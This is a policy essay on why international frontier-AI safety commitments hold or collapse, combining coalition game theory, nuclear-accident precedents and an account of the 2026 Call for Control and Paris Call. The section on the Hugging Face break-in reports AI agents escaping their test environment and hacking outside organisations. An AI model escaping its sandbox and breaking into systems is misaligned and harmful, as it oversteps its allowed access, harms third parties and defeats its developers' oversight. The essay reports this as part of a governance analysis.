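Every government in the equal group has a cost of 3, while costs in the unequal group are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average is 3 in both groups, and the commitment holds in both, but the government with a cost of 5 is already at its limit.

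Now a shock adds 1 to every cost. In the equal group, each cost rises to 4, which is still below 5, so nobody leaves. In the unequal group, the costs become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The government with a cost of 6 leaves, which reduces the value of staying to 4. The government with a cost of 5 then leaves, followed by those with costs of 4 and 3. The last government, now alone, would gain 1 point from staying at a cost of 2, so it leaves too.

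The unequal group collapses even though keeping all five members in would have been worth 25 points in total and cost 20. If someone relieved the most exposed government of 1 unit of cost, it would stay, and so would the others. The government with the lowest cost could take on that unit itself. Its cost would rise from 2 to 3, still leaving it 2 points better off than after a collapse.

More dispersion does not always make a group weaker. Costs of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 also average 3, but their standard deviation is 1.33 times their average, compared with 0.47 times for the unequal group above. The fifth government never joins, because 11 is more than the commitment could ever be worth to it. The other four can withstand a shock of 3. It raises their costs to 4, which is exactly what a group of four is worth. The same shock raises every cost in the equal group to 6, and the group breaks up.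 But the four remaining governments may not achieve much if the government that stayed out has the most to restrain.

| Costs before the shock | Shock | Costs after the shock | Members left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 for everyone | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 for everyone | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 for everyone, with 1 unit of relief for the most exposed | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 5 |
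| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 for the most exposed only | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 4 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 for everyone | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | 3 for everyone | 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 4; the fifth never joined |

If a shock affects only the most exposed government, that government leaves and the other four stay, because they can still bear their costs. For the commitment to collapse entirely, a shock must raise every government's costs when several are already close to leaving.

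### Can unlike countries hold together?

Economists have studied this question mainly for environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) reasoned that because no third party can enforce such a treaty, it lasts only if it is *self-enforcing*. This usually means that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. In the standard models, only two or three countries typically join, according to the review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026).

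Most of these models assume identical countries. Economists long believed that countries that differ would form even smaller groups unless they compensated one another. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) calls this belief a "folk theorem" because nobody had proved it. The reasoning behind it is that members choose the policy that is best for the whole group, which gives some of them less than a fair share of the gains and so a reason to leave.

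The closest published result to the five-member example is in *International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2018), which shows that an agreement that is stable among identical countries can break up if the countries are unequally sensitive to pollution. When there are two types of country and they differ enough, any stable group contains only one type. But *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, which models differences in costs and in damages separately, finds that these differences have no important effect on the scope of cooperation if countries make no side payments.

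Finus and McGinty go further and argue that inequality can be an advantage. They show that all countries may stay in without compensation if those that benefit most from the common effort can also contribute at the lowest cost. With well-designed payments, many other distributions of costs and benefits work too, and very unequal groups can do especially well. *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations* (McGinty, 2007) gives the condition for such payments to work: the members' total payoff must exceed the sum of what each would get by leaving. The unequal group in the example meets this condition after the shock, since its members gain 5 points in total by staying and nothing by leaving.

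This is the most serious objection to the claim that unequal costs make a group fragile, but frontier AI does not seem to meet the conditions under which a group can hold together without payments. Countries without frontier developers can keep a testing rule most easily, but their compliance adds almost nothing to safety, however much they would benefit from safer AI. Grabisch and colleagues describe a similar result for climate agreements by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, who found that large groups of dissimilar countries can be stable, but only if they include countries that contribute little. Such an agreement has more members but does not cut emissions by much more.

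### Shocks that make a commitment more valuable

The second premise leaves out a shock's effect on the value of staying. An AI incident may alarm governments and make them want a safety rule more. If the shock in the example had added 1 point to the value of staying as well as to every cost, nobody would have left.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give this objection a formal basis in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They modelled two firms that each decide how fast to advance their technology while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by departing from alone. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back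 are both equilibria. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the US and China.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they rate how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. A state that rates a catastrophe below 1.6 races whatever its rival does, and one that rates it above 8.9 pauses whatever its rival does. In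 between, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause. An incident that raised both states' ratings from 1 to 3 would therefore make a joint pause possible, but only if they trusted each other to pause.

Greater danger doesn't always make a commitment easier to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a three-year pause agreed by a leading country and another that is six months behind. Either country can secretly resume work, and the pause depends on each believing that the other would respond by restarting its own programme. In a version where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible and inspections can't deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

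Gan also shows that a commitment can fail without any shock. In the main version of the model, each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances while its rival waits, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. A country that cheats falls back to 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. If inspectors detect cheating an average of *m* times a month and the other country has *w* months to respond, this chance is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A shorter response time therefore requires more intensive inspection.

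Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. In the model, the second country would need 12 months to reach the leader if it started when the pause began, but only about 7 if it started 18 months later. Adequate inspection therefore costs more as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. The payoffs are illustrative, so the exact date is unreliable, but the model gives a reason to expect a pause to become harder to keep even if nothing dramatic happens.

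### Free-riding on the members that stay

The third premise conflicts with a central idea in the theory of self-enforcing agreements. If a treaty reduces a danger that all countries share, a country can leave and still benefit from the efforts of those that stay. Its gain from leaving grows with the number of members that remain.

In a second illustration, five identical countries work on a common problem. Each unit of effort by any country gives every country 1 point, and a country that makes *q* units of effort loses *q*²/2 points. Countries acting alone make 1 unit each. Members of a group also count the benefit to the other members, so each makes as many units as the group has members.

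When all five countries are members, each makes 5 units of effort and ends up with 12.5 points. If one leaves, it cuts its effort to 1 unit and the other four cut theirs to 4 units each. Total effort is then 17 units, and the country that left gets 16.5 points net of its own effort, a gain of 4. The remaining members get 9 each. A second country would get 10.5 by leaving, a gain of only 1.5. The three remaining members would then have 6.5 points each, and a third country would gain nothing by leaving because it would still get 6.5. Each exit makes the next one less attractive, so the group settles at three members.

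Frontier AI commitments partly resemble both examples. A rule that makes a catastrophe less likely also benefits countries that ignore it, which encourages free-riding. But a limit on development weakens a country's competitive position, most of all when a rival stops observing the limit. In Gan's model, the worst outcome for a country is to wait while the other advances. Comparing test methods is also less useful when fewer institutes take part. The third premise is therefore most plausible for restraint between rivals and for technical cooperation. It is less plausible for a country like Canada, which has no frontier lead to lose and might still want other members to keep testing their models after one member had stopped.

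Governments may also consider who else might leave before they decide to go, as countries do in a model by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis that Grabisch and colleagues describe. In the illustration above, the first country tempted to leave would expect a second to follow. Leaving would then give it 10.5 points instead of 16.5, which is less than the 12.5 it gets by staying, so it would stay. The prospect of further exits can therefore hold a group together, provided governments care about what happens after the first one, which a leader facing an election soon may not.

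### Elections and successors

These models treat each country as a single decision-maker. But an election can bring in a government with different supporters, which can change the cost of keeping the commitment even if the commitment and the technology stay the same.

In *Reelection and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018) studied negotiations in which one government might lose office before the talks end. Any agreement it signs before the election becomes the starting point for later renegotiation, and neither side can promise how it will bargain then. They found that the prospect of a new government can sometimes make agreement more likely and sometimes cause talks to fail. One possible explanation is that a foreign government that expects a difficult successor may want to settle quickly, or it may see no point in making concessions for a deal the successor will abandon. Buisseret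 and Bernhardt mention the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as examples of the risk that successors will not honour an agreement.

Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, argue that leaders seeking re-election may prefer treaties that a later government might not keep. If there is no treaty, or one so strong that any government would comply, the incumbent and the challenger will act alike in office, which gives voters no reason to prefer the incumbent. With a weak treaty, compliance depends on who wins, and the incumbent can design the treaty so that this difference attracts votes. They also predict that leaders will promise too much and rely on technology instead of sanctions to encourage compliance.

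If this theory is right, part of the difference in costs is deliberate, because the treaty is meant to be easier for one political party to keep than for another. The theory predicts treaties that are overambitious and lack sanctions. The AI declarations lack sanctions but are hardly overambitious. The theory also requires voters to know and care whether the government complies, which is unlikely for these declarations. A simpler explanation for the lack of sanctions is that governments with large AI industries would not have signed anything stronger.

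Elections can also support cooperation. Conconi and Sahuguet's *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* models two countries in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The countries' leaders serve limited terms that start at different times. In the model, full cooperation lasts only if the leaders can be re-elected, because a leader who may stay in office has a reason to protect the relationship. An American president in a second term lacks this incentive, though the president's party may still have it.

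### What high compliance can hide

A group can avoid most of these difficulties by promising very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, in response to scholars who had found that states generally comply with treaties even when there is little enforcement. Those scholars concluded that better management, such as help for states that have trouble complying, mattered more than penalties. Downs and colleagues largely accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. Governments choose what a treaty requires and whether to join it. If they mostly write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, their compliance record will be excellent, but it won't show how they would behave under a demanding treaty.

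The relevant quality is *depth*, which is how far a commitment requires members to depart from what they would have done without it. Nearly all drivers would comply with a motorway speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour, but it would hardly slow anyone down. Judging whether a commitment works therefore requires estimating how governments would have behaved without it. Britain set up its AI safety institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. This was consistent with the summit's declaration, but a government that had organized a summit on AI safety would probably have wanted such an institute anyway.

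Asking for less can keep a group together, because differences in cost matter little until a commitment becomes demanding. Suppose the unequal group in the first illustration halves its requirements after the shock. Suppose also that this halves the value of staying but cuts costs to a quarter, because the last steps were the most expensive. The highest cost then falls from 6 to 1.5, while staying is worth 2.5 to each member. All five therefore stay, but their commitment has half its original effect.

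Downs and colleagues' argument is hard to refute. Nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty, so a sceptic can always say that a government with a good record would have acted the same way anyway. Shallow agreements can still be useful. For instance, if governments agree on how to test models, a later rule about test results becomes easier to write. But a good record under a shallow AI commitment is poor evidence that its members would keep a deeper one.

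Enforcement alone may not solve the problem either. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. If it punishes only members that break the rules, a member with high costs can escape punishment by leaving. Strong trade restrictions could deter exit, but Barrett warns that they may lack credibility and legitimacy. He suggests dividing the problem into separate, linked agreements. For AI, that might mean keeping cooperation on test methods separate from any rule on delaying releases, so that a dispute over the rule would not end both.

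### Does it make sense to count members equally?

In the first illustration, any government's exit reduces the value of staying by the same amount, which is unrealistic for frontier AI.

Suppose instead that the members contribute to the 5 points in proportion to their computing power. With the shares given earlier (75% for the US, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else), the US contributes 3.75 points, China 0.75 and three smaller members 0.5 between them. If the US has a cost of 6 after the shock and the other four have costs of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the US leaves. The value of staying then falls from 5 to 1.25, which is below every other member's cost, so they all leave at once.

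If the US instead has a cost of 2, China a cost of 3 and the smaller members costs of 4, 5 and 6, the members with costs of 5 and 6 leave. The value of staying falls only to 4.67, so the other three remain. The five costs, and therefore their dispersion, are the same in both cases. The first case is closer to frontier AI if the US has the highest cost of keeping a rule that could delay releases.

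Formal models of AI agreements usually avoid the problem by including only two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by citing the extreme concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. A two-player agreement ends when either player leaves, so there can be no chain of exits. The important question is then how much a defector gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for example, compares agreements between two blocs by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race.

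In these models, the effect of inequality depends on what is unequal. Gan finds that the country that gains less from cooperation limits how much inspection the two can agree on, just as the most exposed member decides whether the five-member group holds. If each country would have half the control after a race, cooperation lasts 18.9 months. If the leader would have 60%, it lasts only 2.9 months, because the second country has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from cheating. Equal stakes are not the most stable arrangement, however, since cooperation lasts 25.7 months if the leader would have 45%.

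A gap in capability can also help cooperation, because rivals that are nearly equal have less time to respond to cheating. If the second country is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and cooperation is impossible at Gan's main inspection cost.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the weaker competitor may be the one that refuses to pause. If the leader would have a 95% chance of winning when both states behave alike, and the other assumptions stay the same, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The rival races unless it considers a catastrophe about 3.9 times as bad as winning is good. This makes China more likely than the US to reject a pause, whereas the comparison of domestic costs suggests that the US is more likely to. Which of them would leave first depends on whether foreign competition or domestic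 pressure influences each government more.

A commitment may also fail because of a country outside the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power used to train AI, signed by China and the members of NATO. Finke assumes that signatories cannot shut down one another's systems, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They might plausibly withdraw if an outside country that had been far behind acquired enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit. Every signatory might then want to leave, whatever its domestic costs.

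The game models by Gan, by Roussel and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh cannot show how much domestic politics matters, because none of them includes an election or a legislature. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and give the American four-year presidential cycle as an example of what they omit. Models with more members have a related weakness. In *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), countries that have signed an agreement act as a single player and never revisit how they divided the gains, but a government whose costs have suddenly risen would probably want to renegotiate that division.

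## Incidents as shocks

An AI incident may convince every government in a group that they need a common safety rule, or it may set the governments that want the rule against the one whose companies would pay for it. Two nuclear accidents suggest how much governments will promise each other after a disaster and how differently they react at home. The record of AI incidents is shorter, but since July 2026 it has included one serious enough to draw the attention of heads of government.

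### The case that a crisis helps

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that a crisis may make coordination on AI possible. It starts from the view that binding agreements are close to impossible under present conditions, because of obstacles that better summits would not remove. The US can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from doing so by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many other countries worry about losing access to American or Chinese technology.

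A severe crisis might make coordination on frontier AI easier, because it would make doing nothing worse. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to shorten the time for decisions, weaken vetoes and make coordination look like a solution. Their examples include AI failures that freeze financial markets and a model that turns out to be under less human control than everyone had assumed. Tsebelis's theory of veto players gives one reason why a crisis could have these effects. If it makes the status quo much worse for everyone, each veto player will prefer a wider range of new policies to the status quo, and a previously unacceptable rule may pass.

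They draw lessons from three past crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. After the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, governments strengthened their cybersecurity authorities. The COVID-19 pandemic is their cautionary tale, because the global response was disjointed. They conclude that crises often produce governance of some kind, though not reliably good governance, and that the response works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring are already in place. They therefore recommend that governments and companies prepare:

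- treaty frameworks and modular agreements that governments can adopt quickly, with "red lines" settled in advance
- safety institutes with a formal role in a crisis, the money to carry it out, and conditions that trigger it
- technical means of intervening, such as protocols for shutting down a model
- ways of explaining a crisis that win public support without spreading panic or blaming the wrong party
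- diplomatic back-channels and contacts between experts
- trusted arrangements for companies to share information with governments

The three cases were all large enough that governments had to respond somehow, so they are weak evidence of how often governments do not respond to smaller incidents. A crisis also weakens a veto only if continuing to use it hurts the holder politically at home.

### Agreements that follow a change at home

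In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, treats that price as decisive. Leicht begins with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of the leading naval powers. They signed it more than three years after the First World War ended, and the race to build warships had strained their economies throughout that time. By Leicht's account, the race stopped when Britain could no longer afford it and the US had little need for more naval power, after good arguments had failed to stop it.

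No accident at sea preceded the Washington Naval Treaty, so a slow rise in costs can evidently lead countries to agree to limits, as other writers expect a sudden crisis to do. The treaty was vulnerable to later changes in domestic politics. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, after naval officers who opposed arms limits had gained the upper hand.

Leicht doubts that governments can settle much about AI before a problem is pressing, because they lack incentives and keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation about consumer markets and almost failed when AI became a political issue and more senior politicians reopened compromises their officials had reached. A treaty that takes years to negotiate would go through several such changes. He instead expects leaders to negotiate narrow agreements in a hurry, once AI misuse, an expensive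 race or mass migration after economic disruption has given them a common interest. His model is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, although he points out that it did not last.

Leicht and Chatham House both want short, modular proposals ready for use, but they predict different responses to an incident. Chatham House's view implies that a sufficiently alarming incident should get even reluctant governments to negotiate. Leicht's view is that whom an incident affects matters more than its size, and that one that leaves the American government's incentives unchanged will lead to little cooperation, because most frontier models come from the US.

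### Focusing events

Political scientists have studied the same question inside countries. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affect the American policy agenda. He called an event a *focusing event* if it is sudden and fairly rare, and does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future. The harm must be concentrated in one area or one community of interest. The public and policymakers must also learn of the event at practically the same time, so neither officials nor industry can prepare a response before everyone else knows.

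A focusing event helps groups that have been losing an argument. They can point to the damage as proof that current policy has failed, recruit supporters and demand attention, while those who benefit from the policy try to portray the event as an isolated accident. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

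Birkland also found that the response depends on who is already organized. Seismologists and engineers had long worked on making buildings safer, so they had proposals to offer after an earthquake. Hurricanes had no comparable professional community, so debate after a hurricane tended to concentrate on relief. This supports the advice to prepare, but it also means that an event gives an opportunity to people who already have solutions and rarely creates new solutions.

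### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet authorities announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, adopted two conventions.

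Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must tell others without delay about an accident that may spread dangerous radioactive material across a border. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and information that helps other countries protect their people. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. Under the second convention, which covers emergency assistance, a state that receives a request for help must answer promptly but may refuse.

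Neither convention contains a safety standard for reactors or a right to inspect them. A government could comply fully while running a dangerous reactor, as long as it warned its neighbours of an accident. The conventions were therefore shallow, but they did require the kind of warning that the Soviet government had failed to give in April.

Several things made it easy to agree quickly. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency assistance in the two years before, so negotiators had a starting point. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an early-warning system in a televised address in May 1986. His government had suffered for its secrecy, and promising to report future accidents repaired some of the damage while placing little burden on its nuclear industry. The notification convention also needed only three states' consent to enter into force, which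 it did that October.

Rules on reactor safety took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. It requires members to follow general principles and submit reports for other members to review, and it has no penalties. Wilkinson and colleagues are right that Chernobyl set off the development of international nuclear safety norms, but the quick result was an agreement to exchange information.

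### Fukushima and the politics of one accident

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Every country with nuclear power got the same new information from the accident, but their governments responded very differently.

In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. In June, parliament voted by a large majority to close the rest by the end of 2022, and the last three shut down in April 2023. France kept its reactors, which produced about three-quarters of its electricity, and Britain continued to plan new ones after its chief nuclear inspector found no reason to restrict the existing plants.

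Bettina Wittneben's *The impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on European energy policy* (2012) compares Germany and Britain and offers five explanations for their different responses: German politicians faced elections, the media in the two countries reported the accident differently, Germans trusted renewable energy more, Germany had a long history of resistance to nuclear power, and Germans felt closer to the Japanese. Two countries are too few to show which explanation mattered most, but the timing of the elections is clear. Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed for almost 58 years, voted 16 days after the tsunami. The party lost power there to a coalition led by the first Green premier of any German state.

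Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2015) used household surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain to measure how the Fukushima accident affected public opinion. Environmental concern rose significantly among Germans, probably in part because they feared a similar meltdown at home, and fell again after the government acted. Support for the Greens rose across Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain it rose only among people who lived near reactors.

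Germany had also already passed a law to phase out nuclear power, in 2002, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. Merkel's extension had weakened that law against strong opposition. The accident allowed the anti-nuclear side to win an argument that was already close. Britain had no such dispute to reopen, and France would have had to replace most of its electricity supply to give up nuclear power.

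These differences reappeared when governments tried to strengthen the international rules. Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required operators to improve existing reactors as well as make new ones safer. This would have cost much more in countries with many old reactors than in countries with few. The US and Russia were among those that opposed it. In February 2015, the members settled for a non-binding declaration that existing reactors should be improved where reasonably practicable.

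After Chernobyl, governments quickly accepted a duty that placed little burden on any of them, but after Fukushima they could not agree on a binding duty that would have burdened some far more than others, even though the accident had shown why it might be needed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that some of their models had also broken into other organizations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

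The break-in meets some of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden, and it suggested that more capable systems could do greater harm. But the harm fell on a few companies, and most voters would have noticed no effect on their own lives. The public also had to rely on the companies involved to learn what had happened, whereas Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident.

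For several weeks, governments showed little sign of wanting stricter rules. On 2 September, G20 ministers, including those of China and Russia, unanimously endorsed an American text called the Carolina Principles. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles advise governments to regulate AI sector by sector, consider the drawbacks of delaying a useful product, and avoid creating new regulatory bodies.

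Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic, then said on 8 September that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Days later, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint statement with other leaders. Støre had recruited some of them by text message. According to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that his country would join.

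Press reports differ on how many countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The full text lists 22 signatories, who represent 20 states and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission, which is the total if Finland is counted twice. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale* gives 22 states, apparently counting every signatory as a country. The statement remained open for signature, so the total may have changed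 since.

The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

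The world leaders' statement on frontier AI oversight is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Signing it therefore placed very few immediate constraints on governments. It could constrain them more later, since a government that has asked for mandatory tests will find it harder to oppose them.

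The list of signatories fits the idea that governments with less to lose at home find it easier to ask for strict rules. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* observes that most of the countries pressing for global safeguards use AI from elsewhere and do not host its leading developers. Among the seven countries in the earlier table of estimated domestic costs, Canada (low) and Germany (low to medium) signed, while the US, Britain and France, with higher estimates, did not. Japan is the exception, because it has the same estimate as Germany but did not sign. The list is weak evidence, however, because leaders assembled it partly through personal contacts, and some governments may be missing only because nobody persuaded them in time.

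### The American answer

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the US would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI. The next day his science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international discussion of AI must not drift towards global governance, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

China did not sign the Call either, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that governments should soon form a global framework by consensus. Consensus would give China a veto, so Fu's support for the principle committed his government to very little. He also attacked Pax Silica, an American programme meant to make Western supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China.

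Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 24 September. They agreed to set up a channel for their countries to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents. Asked about deeper cooperation, Trump said he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot."

The channel resembles the 1986 notification convention. China and the US promise to warn each other, but neither has to change how its companies build or test models. The channel is narrower than the convention in one respect, because other countries that an incident might affect have no right to a warning. It may still be valuable, for example if one government has to decide quickly whether an attack on its networks was deliberate or came from a system that had escaped its developer's control.

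Leicht's argument explains the American position better than Chatham House's does. The incident began in an American company and alarmed some of the industry's own leaders, but it didn't change what the president thought he would gain by accepting outside rules. America's lead over China was a reason to refuse them. Domestic pressures over the AI race were also rising. Roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres, and local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026). Investors were also charging technology companies more to borrow. These pressures are closer to those that ended the naval race, but they come from electricity bills and debt, and a president can respond to them without an agreement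 with China.

The naval comparison also holds only if both sides want a limit at the same time. The Brussels Times argues that a slowdown in 2026 would preserve the American lead just when China is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster. On that view, each government has its own reason to refuse. Trump and Xi did promise to meet again in China within two months, and China had already chosen Shenzhen to host the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Unless they agree at that meeting to limit models or require testing, the two governments will have committed to telling each other about accidents but not to any joint work to prevent them.

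### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Unlike the September statement, it contains promises by companies as well as governments.

The sources differ on which governments signed. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

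There is good reason to prefer the Dutch list, because it comes from a government that signed. But its nine names exactly match France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so an official could have copied the list of participants by mistake. The lists of companies also differ, since the Dutch ministry names nine and Stanciuc adds a tenth, Sakana AI of Japan. All nine governments certainly took part and six certainly signed, but the Dutch list is the only evidence that Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK signed.

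The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the US did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, making commitments that their government would not make. Google and Meta did not sign.

Most of the September signatories, including Germany and Spain, are not on the Paris list. They also did not attend the Paris meeting, and the Paris text neither replaces nor cancels the September one, so their absence from the list is not evidence that they changed their positions.

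### Why France, Japan and Britain came in November

The two texts cover much of the same ground, but they ask for different things.

| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Developers support independent evaluation where appropriate and in line with existing practice |
| Standards | Governments coordinate common standards | A common framework for evaluation; national authorities set or recognize safety standards |
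| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Aligned definitions and timely sharing; governments and companies consider a cooperation mechanism |
| New international institution | UN members explore one | None proposed |
| Shutting models down | Not covered | Developers install the means to do so, including during training and internal use |
| Whistleblowers | Not covered | Governments offer confidential channels |
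| Company signatures | None | Nine or ten |

The November text is more detailed about what developers should do, but it leaves governments more freedom. National authorities decide which safety standards apply, and the text no longer describes testing as mandatory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement.

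The French government probably did not object to the aims of the September text. Two days after it was published, France's foreign minister called for global governance of AI at a Security Council meeting that France had initiated. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that France and other absent governments may have wanted to launch a text of their own instead of signing someone else's. The Paris meeting fits this explanation, since Macron hosted it and announced the result. The text also suited French industry. It calls for preserving the benefits of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and Mistral, which publishes many such models, signed it.

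The reason Britain gave, according to ChannelNews, was that the prime minister preferred to develop AI safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Andy Burnham took this plan to the Paris meeting and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain gave up nothing by attending. The Paris text gives a role to the network of institutes that Britain coordinates, whereas a new UN institution might have competed with that network.

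Japan's motives are harder to establish. At the November meeting its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment and mentioned the work of Japan's own institute, but she also stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. That position fits a text that leaves standards to national authorities better than one that requires tests and has an international body verify compliance. Japan's AI law has no penalties for companies, so a promise of mandatory testing might have required a new law.

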